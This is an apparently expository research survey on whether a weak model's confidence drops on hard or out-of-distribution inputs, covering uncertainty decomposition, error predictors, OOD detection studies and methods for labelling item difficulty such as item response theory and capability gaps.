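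*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows how this error can be mistaken for noise. It divides a model's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over many training runs, and variance is the scatter of individual runs around that average. Ensembles and most Bayesian methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from variance alone. If a network also learns to predict how noisy the data is, it fits that prediction to its own errors, so its noise estimate includes systematic error.

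One example is a curve with a single input, x. When x is below 0.4, the curve is a sine wave that goes through more than seven cycles with hardly any noise. For larger x, it is simple but noisy. A deep ensemble failed to learn the wave because of regularization, which discourages networks from fitting complicated curves. In that region, the ensemble overestimated the noise, while its estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low. The true noise variance at x = 0.2 is 0.0016, but a network that fitted a flat line through the middle of the wave would have an average squared error of about 0.5, which could be counted as noise.

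The networks receive x and could in principle represent the curve, including its wave, so the bias here comes from how they were trained. A feature that a model can't represent causes bias in the same way, but more training won't remove that bias. Jiménez and colleagues got similar results with other methods and on a real dataset. They also found that the ensemble missed part of the variance because all its members learned from the same data. Their experiments are on predicting numbers, so they don't show how much of a language model's error is misattributed in this way.

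Total confidence can still fall when epistemic uncertainty stays low. Total uncertainty is the sum of the epistemic and noise estimates, so error that is counted as noise instead of epistemic uncertainty still raises the total. In the sine-wave region, the inflated noise estimate makes the ensemble less certain overall, as it should. In case A, the largest class probability drops to 0.50 on the hard inputs even though the networks all agree. Someone who looked only at epistemic uncertainty, in order to ignore inputs that are merely noisy, would miss these inputs. In case B, neither measure separates hard inputs from easy ones, because the extra noise is spread evenly over both.

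Ordinary labels, with one per input, can't show whether a model's doubt comes from noise or from missing knowledge. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns a 50% chance of needing a cast to each X-ray in a set. All the scans may be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which. One label per scan can't distinguish these cases, but if two doctors label each scan independently, they will disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

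Second labels could also help separate film reviews that need a stronger model from ones like "I saw it on a Tuesday". Suppose the weak model gives 0.5 to a group of reviews, and pairs of readers disagree on 10% of them. If every review is either clear to readers or a pure toss-up, about 20% are toss-ups, and the weak model is missing something on the rest. But Ahdritz and colleagues' method gives every input in a group the same epistemic uncertainty, so it doesn't identify which reviews need a stronger model.

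### Predicting the errors directly

One response to the bias problem is to measure a model's lack of knowledge by its errors. In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, which is the model's expected error on an input minus that of the best possible predictor. They train a second model to predict the first one's errors, then subtract an estimate of the noise. Without such an estimate, they treat the predicted error as an upper limit on epistemic uncertainty.

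They illustrate this with a Gaussian process, a model that draws a curve with an error band around it. They fitted one to points at the two ends of a range, and the true curve ran outside the band in the middle. When they added five points there and refitted the process, the band almost vanished everywhere and did not reflect the earlier mistake. The second model had learned from the size of that mistake and gave more sensible estimates. Jiménez and colleagues agree that predicting errors is robust to bias, but note that it requires training and maintaining another model.

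This second model is also limited by the information it receives. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can improve on the first model's own estimate of its error only if the first model fails a test called multicalibration. A model fails this test if it is miscalibrated on some group of inputs identifiable from the available information. The paper considers second models that receive only the first model's output, ones that also receive the input, and ones that also receive a representation of the input, from the first model or elsewhere. In the paper's experiments, second models did better as the first model's multicalibration got worse.

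In case B, neither the weak model's output nor its activations help predict its errors, so any warning would have to come from something else. A stronger model's activations might separate the 300 hard inputs from the rest. The error predictor could then replace 0.815 with 0.50 for the hard inputs and 0.95 for the others, which would lower its squared error by 0.0425, the grouping loss. An error predictor that read the raw text could do the same if it could recognize the sarcasm itself.

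The network that Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained to select labels takes the weak model's activations as input. By Gollakota and colleagues' argument, it can therefore use information that the weak model represents but doesn't reflect in its confidence, though not information that the weak model never had. *DEUP*'s approach also requires some correct labels to identify the first model's errors, and these may be scarce in weak-to-strong training.

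*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the result to models that abstain when their confidence is low. How well such a model ranks its answers depends on how well it can predict its own errors, and better recalibration alone won't give it that ability.

### Recognizing a hard input without being able to solve it

A weak model can learn to be less confident on hard inputs even if it cannot represent the feature that makes them hard. Similarly, a pupil who has never learned calculus can recognize an integral sign and expect to get the question wrong. If hard inputs tend to be longer or to contain rarer words, the model can learn that its usual cue is less reliable on them. This doesn't contradict the invariance argument, because these inputs also differ in something the model does represent.

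Suppose that in case B, 80% of the hard inputs contain a rare word, compared with 10% of the easy ones. That makes 240 hard and 70 easy inputs with a rare word, and the cue gives the right answer on 60% of them. On the remaining 690 inputs it is right 91% of the time. If the model is calibrated on each group, its confidence is 0.60 when there is a rare word and 0.91 when there isn't, and its difficulty AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.85. Its accuracy doesn't change, because it still follows the cue on every input and gets 815 right.

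A model can learn to be less confident on inputs with rare words without a special training method. The cue fails more often on these inputs during training, and the usual losses penalize confident errors, so training lowers the model's confidence on them. However, the model must be able to weight the cue differently when a rare word is present. A model that only adds up a fixed weight for each word may not be able to do that for both cues that favor one label and cues that favor the other.

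Some evidence suggests that real models represent such signs without making full use of them. Chen and colleagues sorted their questions by how many Wikipedia pages link to the person, company or song. Among answers with similar confidence, those about well-known subjects tended to be right more often than those about obscure ones, so confidence either didn't fall on obscure subjects or didn't fall enough. A model could learn to be less confident about unfamiliar names without knowing anything about the people behind them. Separate recalibration worked on the composer questions, which suggests that the model's embeddings contained useful information about which answers to trust. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, which at a given confidence were right more often than average on sketches and less often on embroidery and tattoos.

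None of these experiments tested question length, and a subject's fame is an imperfect measure of whether the model can represent the relevant features. A model may answer a question about an obscure composer wrongly because it never learned the fact, which a larger model might not know either.

Signs of difficulty also produce false alarms. In the rare-word example, 70 of the 310 inputs with low confidence are easy. If Shin and colleagues' algorithm treated all 310 as hard-only, nearly a quarter of its reference inputs would be mislabeled. The model also learned the connection between the sign and difficulty from its training data, so the connection may not hold for unfamiliar inputs.

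### When confidence falls

If a model makes the best use of its representation r(x), its confidence on an input x is the largest value of P(y | r(x)) over the possible answers y. This is the share of the most common correct answer among inputs with the same representation as x. The model's average confidence is lower on hard inputs than on easy ones if enough hard inputs are represented differently from the easy ones, and if no single answer is right for nearly all of those that share a representation. The difference may be a missing cue, as in case A, or a visible sign of difficulty. In case B, the representations don't differ. In case C, they do, but the more common class keeps confidence high.

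A real model that can distinguish certain hard inputs must also learn the right confidence for them, which requires enough labelled examples of those inputs. The image and topic classifiers seem to have learned this for data like their training data, at least for differences they represented internally. On data from other sources, several of them gave the same confidence to different groups of inputs, even though their accuracy varied widely between the groups.

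## What happens on inputs unlike the training data?

A model learns how reliable a cue is by training on labelled examples in which the cue turns out right or wrong. It has no such examples for inputs unlike its training data, called out-of-distribution inputs, so its confidence on them is an extrapolation.

In the logistic model from Shin and colleagues' proof, extrapolation can be arbitrary. Suppose a word never occurs in the training reviews. Each training step changes a word's weight in proportion to how often the word occurs, so this weight keeps its random starting value, say 0.5. If a new review contains the word six times and no other word that has a weight in the model, z is 3 and the confidence is 0.95. Many training procedures also shrink all weights slightly at every step. The unused weight then ends up near zero, and the same review gets a confidence of about 0.5. Both models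 could fit the training data equally well.

Out-of-distribution inputs aren't always hard. Some show a known class in a new way, such as a sketch of a dog given to a classifier trained on photographs of dogs, and the model may still label them correctly. Others belong to a class missing from the training labels, so every available answer is wrong. The class probabilities must still add up to 1, so a ten-class model must give at least one class a probability of 0.1 or more.

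### Dogs among cats and trucks

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training does not require a classifier to learn what separates its classes from everything else. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then tried to detect photographs of dogs using Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's last-layer activations are from the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of the training activations. The AUROC for telling dogs from the known classes was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Cats were the only animals in the training data, so the network could recognize them by features that dogs share.

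Confidence can fail in the same way. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks classified many dogs as trucks, and its largest class probability was about as high for these dogs as for real trucks. These networks were trained on only two or three classes, but a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes was as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary photographs.

Li and colleagues also compared 14 image models, using a confidence threshold that 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs passed. On average, 66.5% of images from three unfamiliar collections also passed. On ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from categories outside the models' 1,000 classes, 83% of images passed with ResNet-18 and 56% with ViT-G/14, a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data. If other tasks follow this pattern, confidence is least informative about unfamiliar inputs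 in weak models, where people would most like to use it.

BART, the only language model in the study, had learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. About 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions passed its confidence threshold. But these pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so BART may have answered many of them correctly, which would make high confidence appropriate. Questions paired with Wikipedia sentences are a better test because they involve a different task. The paper's table shows that 83% to 88% of these pairs passed, depending on the confidence measure, although its text gives a figure above 92%.

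### The oracle test

A detector can fail because the network's features lack the necessary information or because the detector doesn't use it. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the network's features for familiar and unfamiliar images, labelled as such. They then tested it on images not used in training. The oracle has a large advantage over an ordinary detector, which has no labelled unfamiliar images to learn from.

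If the oracle's AUROC is 0.95, Li and colleagues treat the remaining 0.05 as error that no detector using the same features can remove. By the invariance argument, the same limit applies to confidence. The limit is approximate, however, because the oracle is linear. A nonlinear detector might find an unfamiliar image that the oracle misses because it stands out only when two features are considered in combination.

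On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error fell slowly as models grew and was still over 5% for ViT-G/14. The best of six ordinary detectors did considerably worse than the oracle. Much of the difference came from features that vary for reasons unrelated to whether an image is unfamiliar. When the researchers kept only the combinations of features that best separated ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks. But the same selection made detection of textures, plants and animals worse in the one network where they tried it on other collections.

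A weak model might therefore represent signs that an input is hard without anyone knowing in advance which signs to use. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove a more general result, that no detector is guaranteed to do better than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs will occur.

### Ensembles and training on outliers

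Ensembles miss the errors that all their members share, and Li and colleagues argue that ensembles become less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as training data grows. With unlimited data from the known classes, epistemic uncertainty disappears, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. To illustrate this, they trained a new final layer on ResNet-18 features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a statistical approximation to represent many plausible versions of that layer. As they added training images, the versions converged and detection worsened, approaching the performance of a single model. They didn't test an ensemble of full networks in this experiment, which might differ more in the features they learn.

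Outlier exposure, a more direct approach, also trains the network on images from outside its classes, for which it learns to spread its probability evenly over the possible answers. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar image but not handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of the ten classes that were altered or came from a different source. A weak model trained this way could send more inputs to a stronger model partly because it had become worse at answering them.

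Adding an extra "none of these" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. For this method to work, a model would need training examples similar to the hard inputs it will later receive.

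### Missing features and new ones

Despite these failures, confidence distinguishes many collections of unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than chance. In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain this. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) describes it as the idea that networks detect unfamiliar objects because familiar features are missing, rather than by responding to the new features.

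A network computes each class score as a weighted sum of features. An unfamiliar object activates those features less strongly, so the scores shrink. For example, if the scores for two classes are 8 and 2 on a familiar image, the first class gets a probability of 0.998. If an unfamiliar image activates the features a tenth as strongly, the scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and the probability falls to 0.65.

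The hypothesis predicts low confidence on many hard-only inputs because they contain no easy cue to activate the familiar features. If a hard input contains a familiar cue, confidence should stay high. For example, a photograph of a dog beside an unknown animal still activates the network's dog features. On overlap inputs, high confidence is appropriate when the easy cue points to the right answer, but a misleading cue, such as "superb" in a sarcastic review, also keeps confidence high.

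Hiding a familiar feature should also lower confidence. A photo of a dog half hidden behind a sofa may lack features the network learned to associate with dogs, even though dogs are a known class. Low confidence would then show only that familiar features are missing, as with the review "I saw it on a Tuesday".

Sivaprasad and Fritz tested whether measuring new features directly would help detect anomalies. They used a type of network whose computation on each image reduces to a single linear map, which shows what parts of the image the network responds to. The less this map resembled the image, the higher the novelty score. Combining this score with a familiarity score reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks.

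One benchmark, MVTec, contains photographs of manufactured products with defects, so an anomalous image can still be full of familiar features. The combined method had an AUROC of 0.893 on MVTec, compared with 0.864 for a leading method based on familiarity alone. A third method, which compares small patches of each image with normal patches, reached 0.991, presumably because the product's familiar parts couldn't hide the defect. That method did much worse at recognizing entirely new classes.

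A related problem is that networks tend to misclassify new categories with high confidence when these closely resemble known ones, because both activate the same features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", and the dogs in Li and colleagues' work are an example.

### Does confidence rise or fall far from the data?

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) suggests that confidence can rise far from the training data. The paper concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. It proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number pushes such a network's confidence towards 1.

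A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. If you keep scaling up an input, it eventually stays in one region, where each class score changes at a constant rate. For example, if the scores for two classes are 2α and α, where α is the scaling factor, the probability of the first class rises from 0.73 at α = 1 to 0.999 at α = 7. Confidence rises this way as long as no two classes have exactly the same rates of change within a region, a condition that almost any trained network should meet.

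The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have an upper limit. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise, they typically had to multiply it by about 8 before a network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 99.9% confidence, and most of the resulting inputs were no longer valid images. On unfamiliar images with ordinary pixel values, the network's average confidence fell from 0.95 on its own test set to 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.76 on objects from a hundred other classes.

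None of the network's classes was correct for the house numbers or the other objects, so its average confidence of 0.76 or 0.80 was far too high. Its confidence was still useful for distinguishing these unfamiliar images from the CIFAR-10 test set, with an AUROC of about 0.85.

Later work found a more general tendency for confidence to fall. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets. The more easily a simple classifier could distinguish new data from the training data, the closer the networks' predictions came to the best prediction they could make without seeing the input. For a network that classifies inputs, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data.

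Kang and colleagues traced this drift to the networks' activations. Activations from unfamiliar inputs matched the weights of later layers less well and shrank from layer to layer, so the output depended mainly on constants that the network adds regardless of the input. When the researchers set the activations near the end of the network to zero, the constants alone produced nearly the average prediction. The shrinkage fits the familiarity hypothesis, but the hypothesis doesn't explain why the constants should match the class frequencies.

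If one class is much more common than the others, confidence can stay high despite the drift, as in case C. With ten equally common classes, confidence falls towards 0.1.

The evidence is weaker for text than for images. The only text dataset was Amazon reviews, and the test set of reviews by new users included only reviews the model had misclassified. Predictions may therefore have moved towards the average because the model got these reviews wrong, whether or not they were unfamiliar.

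Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced larger activations and moved its predictions away from the average. Speckled noise had the same effect on a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. The network's estimates rose as the noise increased, possibly because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. Noise that resembles a familiar cue can apparently move predictions away from the average even as it makes the image less like the training data.

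More recent results support both sides. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. When an image belonged to none of the classes offered, the top class usually scored lower and the others scored higher, which made the probabilities more even. However, CLIP may have seen many of the missing classes in pretraining, so its lower confidence could mean that none of the offered descriptions fitted well. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) still treats high confidence on unfamiliar inputs as an unsolved problem, and argues that the outliers researchers choose for training often miss the ambiguous regions where overconfidence is most likely.

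### When to expect each behaviour

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that the results on rising and falling confidence are correct under different conditions. A network may continue its last linear trend or fall back on an average, depending partly on its architecture and the number of input dimensions. Normalization layers, which keep activations within a limited range, can prevent the unlimited growth in Hein and colleagues' proof. The paper also points out that class probabilities can't grow without limit, but they can still approach 1, so this limit doesn't prevent overconfidence. Kang and colleagues found similar shrinkage with and without normalization, so networks can drift towards the average without these layers.

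The effect of an unfamiliar input on familiar features seems to be a better guide than its distance from the training data:

| Unfamiliar input | Expected confidence |
|---|---|
| Activates familiar features only weakly | Drifts towards the share of the most common class |
| Contains a familiar cue | Stays close to its usual level for that cue |
| Differs from a known class only in a feature the model never learned | Same as for the known class |
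| Activates familiar features much more strongly than the training data did | Can rise towards 1 unless the architecture limits activations |

For text, the second row may matter most, because a hard question can consist entirely of familiar words, like the exam question about minerals.

Shin and colleagues' weak model labelled inputs from the same datasets it had trained on, so most of its hard inputs were probably in-distribution. Extrapolation matters more when engineers train a weak model on easy examples and then use its confidence to find hard ones.

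## How do researchers decide which inputs are hard?

To test whether confidence falls on hard inputs, researchers first have to label inputs by difficulty. They can build the difficulty into the data, take it from people or from other models' scores, or derive it from the weak model itself. These labels agree less than one might expect, and most don't directly indicate whether the weak model lacks a feature.

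### Inputs with built-in features

The most direct method is to construct each input from an easy part and a hard part. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) did this by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class, but zeros and ones are much easier to tell apart than cars and trucks.

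They also made purely numerical data, for which they defined a feature's difficulty as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes using that feature alone. The easiest feature runs from 0.1 to 1 in one class and from −1 to −0.1 in the other, so a single cut at zero separates them. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts.

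Researchers who build in a hard feature still need to test whether a model uses it. Shah and colleagues did this by replacing one half of each image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that the replaced half no longer predicted the class. When they replaced the digits, the networks did no better than guessing. Replacing the photographs had no effect on any of the four network designs they tried, so the networks were relying entirely on the digits. Such a network stays highly confident even if the photograph contradicts the digit.

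The networks could still learn from the photographs. GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when the researchers trained it on the cars and trucks alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that gets networks to use the photographs in the combined images too. Whether a model can use a feature can therefore depend on how it was trained.

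Burns and colleagues used real text to train classifiers with missing features. They recorded a GPT-4-family model's activations on science questions, then trained simple classifiers on only the first 300 or so numbers from each question's activations. This method controls what information the classifiers lack, but it doesn't identify which inputs are hard, because nobody knows which questions need the remaining numbers.

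Researchers can also control difficulty by generating puzzles. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (2021) includes mazes from 9×9 to 21×21 squares. A larger maze is harder mainly because it takes more steps of the same kind, so a model can fail on it without lacking a feature.

### A known ceiling on accuracy

With constructed data, researchers can also calculate the best accuracy any model could achieve. In a noisy version of Shah and colleagues' numerical data, 10% of the inputs have an easy feature drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever their class. A model that uses only this feature can do no better than chance on those inputs, so its accuracy can't exceed 95%. The other features, which have seven slabs each, still identify the class every time, so a model that uses them could reach 100%. The networks scored about 95% and did not use the seven-slab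 features, although they reached 100% when the researchers removed the easy feature.

For these networks, the noisy 10% are hard-only inputs, because the easy cue is uninformative and other features determine the class. The remaining 90% are overlap inputs. Anyone who generates this data knows which group each input belongs to, and so could compare a network's confidence on the two groups.

Without the slabs, the same 10% would be pure noise, and no model could do better than guess. A network that ignores the slabs would behave the same with or without them. A ceiling therefore separates noise from missing features only if it applies to the whole input. For real data, researchers usually have to estimate this ceiling, for example by collecting several independent labels per input.

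### Human labels

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared six human measures of difficulty: school grade, expert rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. They counted US school science questions from grades 3 to 5 as easy and those from grade 8 as hard. Maths word problems counted as easy if they took two or three steps and hard if they took six to eleven. Llama 2 70B did worse on harder questions whichever measure they used, but the measures correlated only weakly with one another, so a question can be hard by grade level and easy by length.

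Chess puzzles have a more precise human label of difficulty. The website Lichess treats each attempt as a game between the puzzle and the player, and gives both an Elo rating. A puzzle's rating goes up when a player fails to solve it and down when a player succeeds, so puzzles that strong players fail to solve end up with high ratings. Burns and colleagues treated puzzles rated above 2000 as hard and tried several cutoffs for easy puzzles, from 800 to 1300. However, the rating reflects the whole solution, while their models had to predict only the first move. A puzzle with an obvious first move and a difficult continuation would count as hard even if it was easy for the models.

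When human ratings aren't available, researchers sometimes use a language model to estimate them. Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 pick the easier of two questions and turned many of these comparisons into Elo scores. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, though some of these may be easier for small models because they provide more context. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) points out that a model that solves a problem easily may not recognize what an average student would find difficult about it. According to *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), an earlier study found that GPT-4o and o1 roughly matched the measured difficulty of reading questions, but their estimates were too moderate at both extremes, which makes the hardest questions look easier than they are.

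### Error rates and item response theory

Population difficulty is easy to compute once several models have answered the same questions. Bao and colleagues used eight models, so a question's difficulty can take only nine values, from 0/8 to 8/8. When they studied one model's confidence, they calculated difficulty from the other seven. Otherwise the model's own errors would have raised the difficulty of the questions it got wrong, and any signal that predicted its errors would have seemed to predict difficulty too.

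Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability that a model with ability θ correctly answers an item with difficulty b:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

For a model with ability 1:

- On an item with difficulty 0, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73.
- On an item with difficulty 2, P = 1 / (1 + e^(1)) = 0.27.

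Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, fitted this model to 25 current benchmarks. For most of them, they ran 12 language models, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, up to 32 times on each item. They argue that a raw failure rate isn't enough, because difficulty should also depend on how capable the failing models are.

When every model answers every item, the Rasch model's estimate of an item's difficulty depends only on how many models fail it. An item that only the weakest model misses gets the same difficulty as one that only the strongest misses, and items rank in the same order as they would by raw failure rate. Which models fail does matter if the formula includes a chance of guessing correctly, as Sun and colleagues' formula does for multiple-choice questions. A correct answer from a very weak model then has little effect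 on the estimated difficulty because it was probably a guess.

The Rasch model is still useful because it puts models' ability and items' difficulty on one scale. The weak model should get an item wrong more than half the time when the item's difficulty exceeds the model's ability. The Rasch model can also combine results from models that answered different items.

But the model assumes that the items have the same order of difficulty for all solvers. A weak model that lacks one feature breaks this assumption, since it fails on items that need the feature and performs normally on other items of equal difficulty. The estimated difficulty averages over such differences, which are what someone looking for missing features wants to see.

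Difficulty estimates are also fairly noisy. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), 17 language models graded students' answers. The models' estimated ability hardly changed when the researchers used different halves of the answers, but the answers' estimated difficulty changed more with different halves of the models. This is expected because each difficulty estimate rests on only 17 grades.

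A benchmark may also have few items at the difficulty of interest. Sun and colleagues found that the five largest gaps in difficulty between neighbouring items in AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, cover half of the set's difficulty range. An experiment on that set would reveal little about confidence at the difficulty levels within those gaps.

### How far the labels agree

Most comparisons of difficulty labels use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two labels put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

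| Labels compared | Data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of eight models and human difficulty (Bao and colleagues) | HARP, competition maths | 0.354 |
| | E2H-AMC, competition maths | 0.535 |
| Error rates of two separate groups of four models (Bao and colleagues) | HARP | 0.519 |
| | E2H-AMC | 0.849 |
| Rasch difficulty and number of reasoning steps (Kordi and colleagues) | GSM8K, school maths | 0.49 |
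| | MATH, competition maths | −0.08 |
| Rasch difficulty and answer length (Kordi and colleagues) | MATH | 0.56 |
| | MMLU-Pro, many subjects | −0.28 |

The agreement between the two groups of models on HARP depends on how Bao and colleagues divided the models. Across all 35 possible divisions, the correlation ranged from 0.371 to 0.528, with a median of 0.463, so the 0.519 in the table is near the top of the range. On E2H-AMC, the median was 0.818. HARP's questions were multiple choice, and lucky guesses may explain part of the lower agreement on HARP.

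Using only eight models adds noise, which also weakens the correlation with human labels. A standard correction based on the median agreement between groups would raise the correlation from 0.354 to about 0.45 on HARP and from 0.535 to about 0.56 on E2H-AMC. The correction is approximate for rank correlations, but it suggests that most of the disagreement isn't due to the small number of models.

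*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used far more models and often found even less agreement with human labels. It fitted the Rasch model to results from more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets. The difficulty estimates also held for models outside the sample, as Qwen3 models consistently did worse on the items rated harder. Most human measures of difficulty had little or no positive correlation with these estimates.

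This can be true even though Hase and colleagues found that accuracy falls on harder questions by every human measure of difficulty. Human labels can show a trend over thousands of questions and still be a poor guide to whether the model will get any one of them right. For example, if a model gets 80% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, with equal numbers of each, the correlation between the label and whether the model is right is only about 0.12.

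How well human labels match model difficulty also depends on which label is used. The number of reasoning steps was unrelated to model difficulty on MATH, but *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that median model difficulty on a 500-question subset generally rose with the five human-assigned levels. Exceptions included the easiest level in geometry, and the estimates varied more within the harder levels.

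One reason for the disagreement is that things that hardly affect people can cause models to make mistakes. *RIDE* (2025) tested models on maths problems with new wording, distracting details or different numbers. Its researchers assumed that these changes would not affect the difficulty for humans. Accuracy fell by 11.4% on easy questions and 12.9% on medium ones. If difficulty were labelled by model errors, the rewritten problems would count as harder, even though they require the same mathematics.

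### What the strong model can do and the weak one can't

A capability gap, unlike the human and population labels, compares the weak model with a particular stronger one. Researchers train both models on correct labels and then look for new inputs that the strong model gets right and the weak one gets wrong.

The strong model's success suggests that the input contains enough information to determine the answer. The weak model's failure is stronger evidence of a missing feature if that model was trained on correct labels, because it is then less likely to have misunderstood the task or the answer format. This still isn't proof, since the weak model may have needed more examples, or the strong model may have memorized the answer.

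Burns and colleagues used a version of this label that defines an item's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that consistently gets it right after training on correct labels. For example, if only the second of four models, ordered from smallest to largest, gets an item wrong, the item's difficulty is the third model's size, and the first model's success counts as luck. When the researchers added increasingly hard items to the training data, small models' accuracy first rose and then fell. The fall generally began when the items became too hard for the model, which suggests that the label reflects a real limit.

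Chance causes more labelling errors when there are only two models and two possible answers. Suppose the data includes 100 hard-only inputs, which the strong model always gets right and the weak one guesses on. The weak model will be right on about 50, so the label will miss about half of them. If the data also includes 100 toss-ups, on which both models guess independently, the strong model will be right and the weak one wrong on about 25. About a third of the 75 inputs labelled as hard will then be toss-ups. Training several copies of each model and averaging their results would help, provided the copies' guesses differ.

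If researchers label inputs as hard because the weak model got them wrong, and then measure the same model's confidence on them, they are partly testing whether confidence predicts errors, which correctness AUROC measures. They can avoid this by taking the labels from other copies of the weak model, so that the hard group also includes inputs the tested copy got right by luck.

### Loss and training history

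Other labels depend on how easily a model learns an item. Hase and colleagues' seventh measure, minimum description length, averages the probabilities that copies of a model, trained on increasing amounts of data, assign to the correct answer. Suppose three copies assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 to the correct answer on one question, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 on another. The averages are 0.57 and 0.23, so the second question counts as harder.

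Related methods follow a single model during training and flag items on which it stays unsure or wrong. Kordi and colleagues object that these methods take a lot of computation and describe difficulty only for a particular kind of model. A bigger problem for testing confidence arises if difficulty is measured by the final loss of the same model whose confidence is being tested. When a model picks its most probable answer and is right, its confidence is the probability of the correct answer, and its loss rises as that probability falls. Confidence then falls with difficulty by definition on every question the model gets right. Taking the loss from a different model removes this guarantee.

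A high loss can also come from a wrong label. De Souza and Zanchettin (2025) wanted to improve artificial medical data by finding and removing hard items in *Breaking the Barrier of Hard Samples*. To choose between two tools for finding them, they changed some labels and picked the tool whose "hard" group best matched the changed items. This makes sense for cleaning data, but this test favors tools that treat mislabelled items as hard.

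### Mislabelled and ambiguous items

Items with wrong labels, such as mislabelled ImageNet photographs and MMLU questions with wrong answer keys, rise to the top of any ranking by error rate. The Rasch model doesn't prevent this because it counts only failures. Selecting items by a capability gap offers some protection because the strong model's answer has to match the key, which it usually won't if the key is wrong.

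Ambiguous items are harder to exclude. In *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency*, Singh, Keane and Pakrashi (2026) look for them by training many equally good models and checking whether the models' predictions differ on an input or on slightly altered versions of it. In their example, ten models judging university applications split five to five on Mike but all accept Mary, whose grade average is only 0.01 higher. Singh and colleagues count both decisions as unreliable, although checking only Mary's own application would show no disagreement.

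Researchers stress that the result depends on the kind of model used. Weak models may disagree because the answer is unclear or because they all lack a feature that would settle it. Their disagreement therefore can't show whether an input is ambiguous or needs a stronger model.

### The weak model's own confidence

The labeling method that takes the least work is a threshold on the weak model's confidence, such as the change-point threshold that Shin and colleagues use to find hard-only inputs. This may be a good way to select training data, but it can't be evidence that confidence falls on hard inputs. If every input below the threshold is labeled hard and every input above it is labeled easy, the difficulty AUROC is 1.0 for any model, even one with random confidence scores.

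Using one confidence signal to label hard inputs and testing another doesn't necessarily help. With two possible answers, entropy rises whenever the largest class probability falls, so a label based on one gives a perfect result when used to test the other. A stated percentage is less closely tied to the class probabilities, but comparing the two shows only whether the signals agree. Both might fall on long questions, for example, whether or not those questions need a feature the model lacks.

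A confidence threshold also hides cases that count against the claim. If the weak model follows a misleading cue and gives an answer with high confidence, the threshold puts the input in the easy group.

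## How should an experiment be designed to test the claim?

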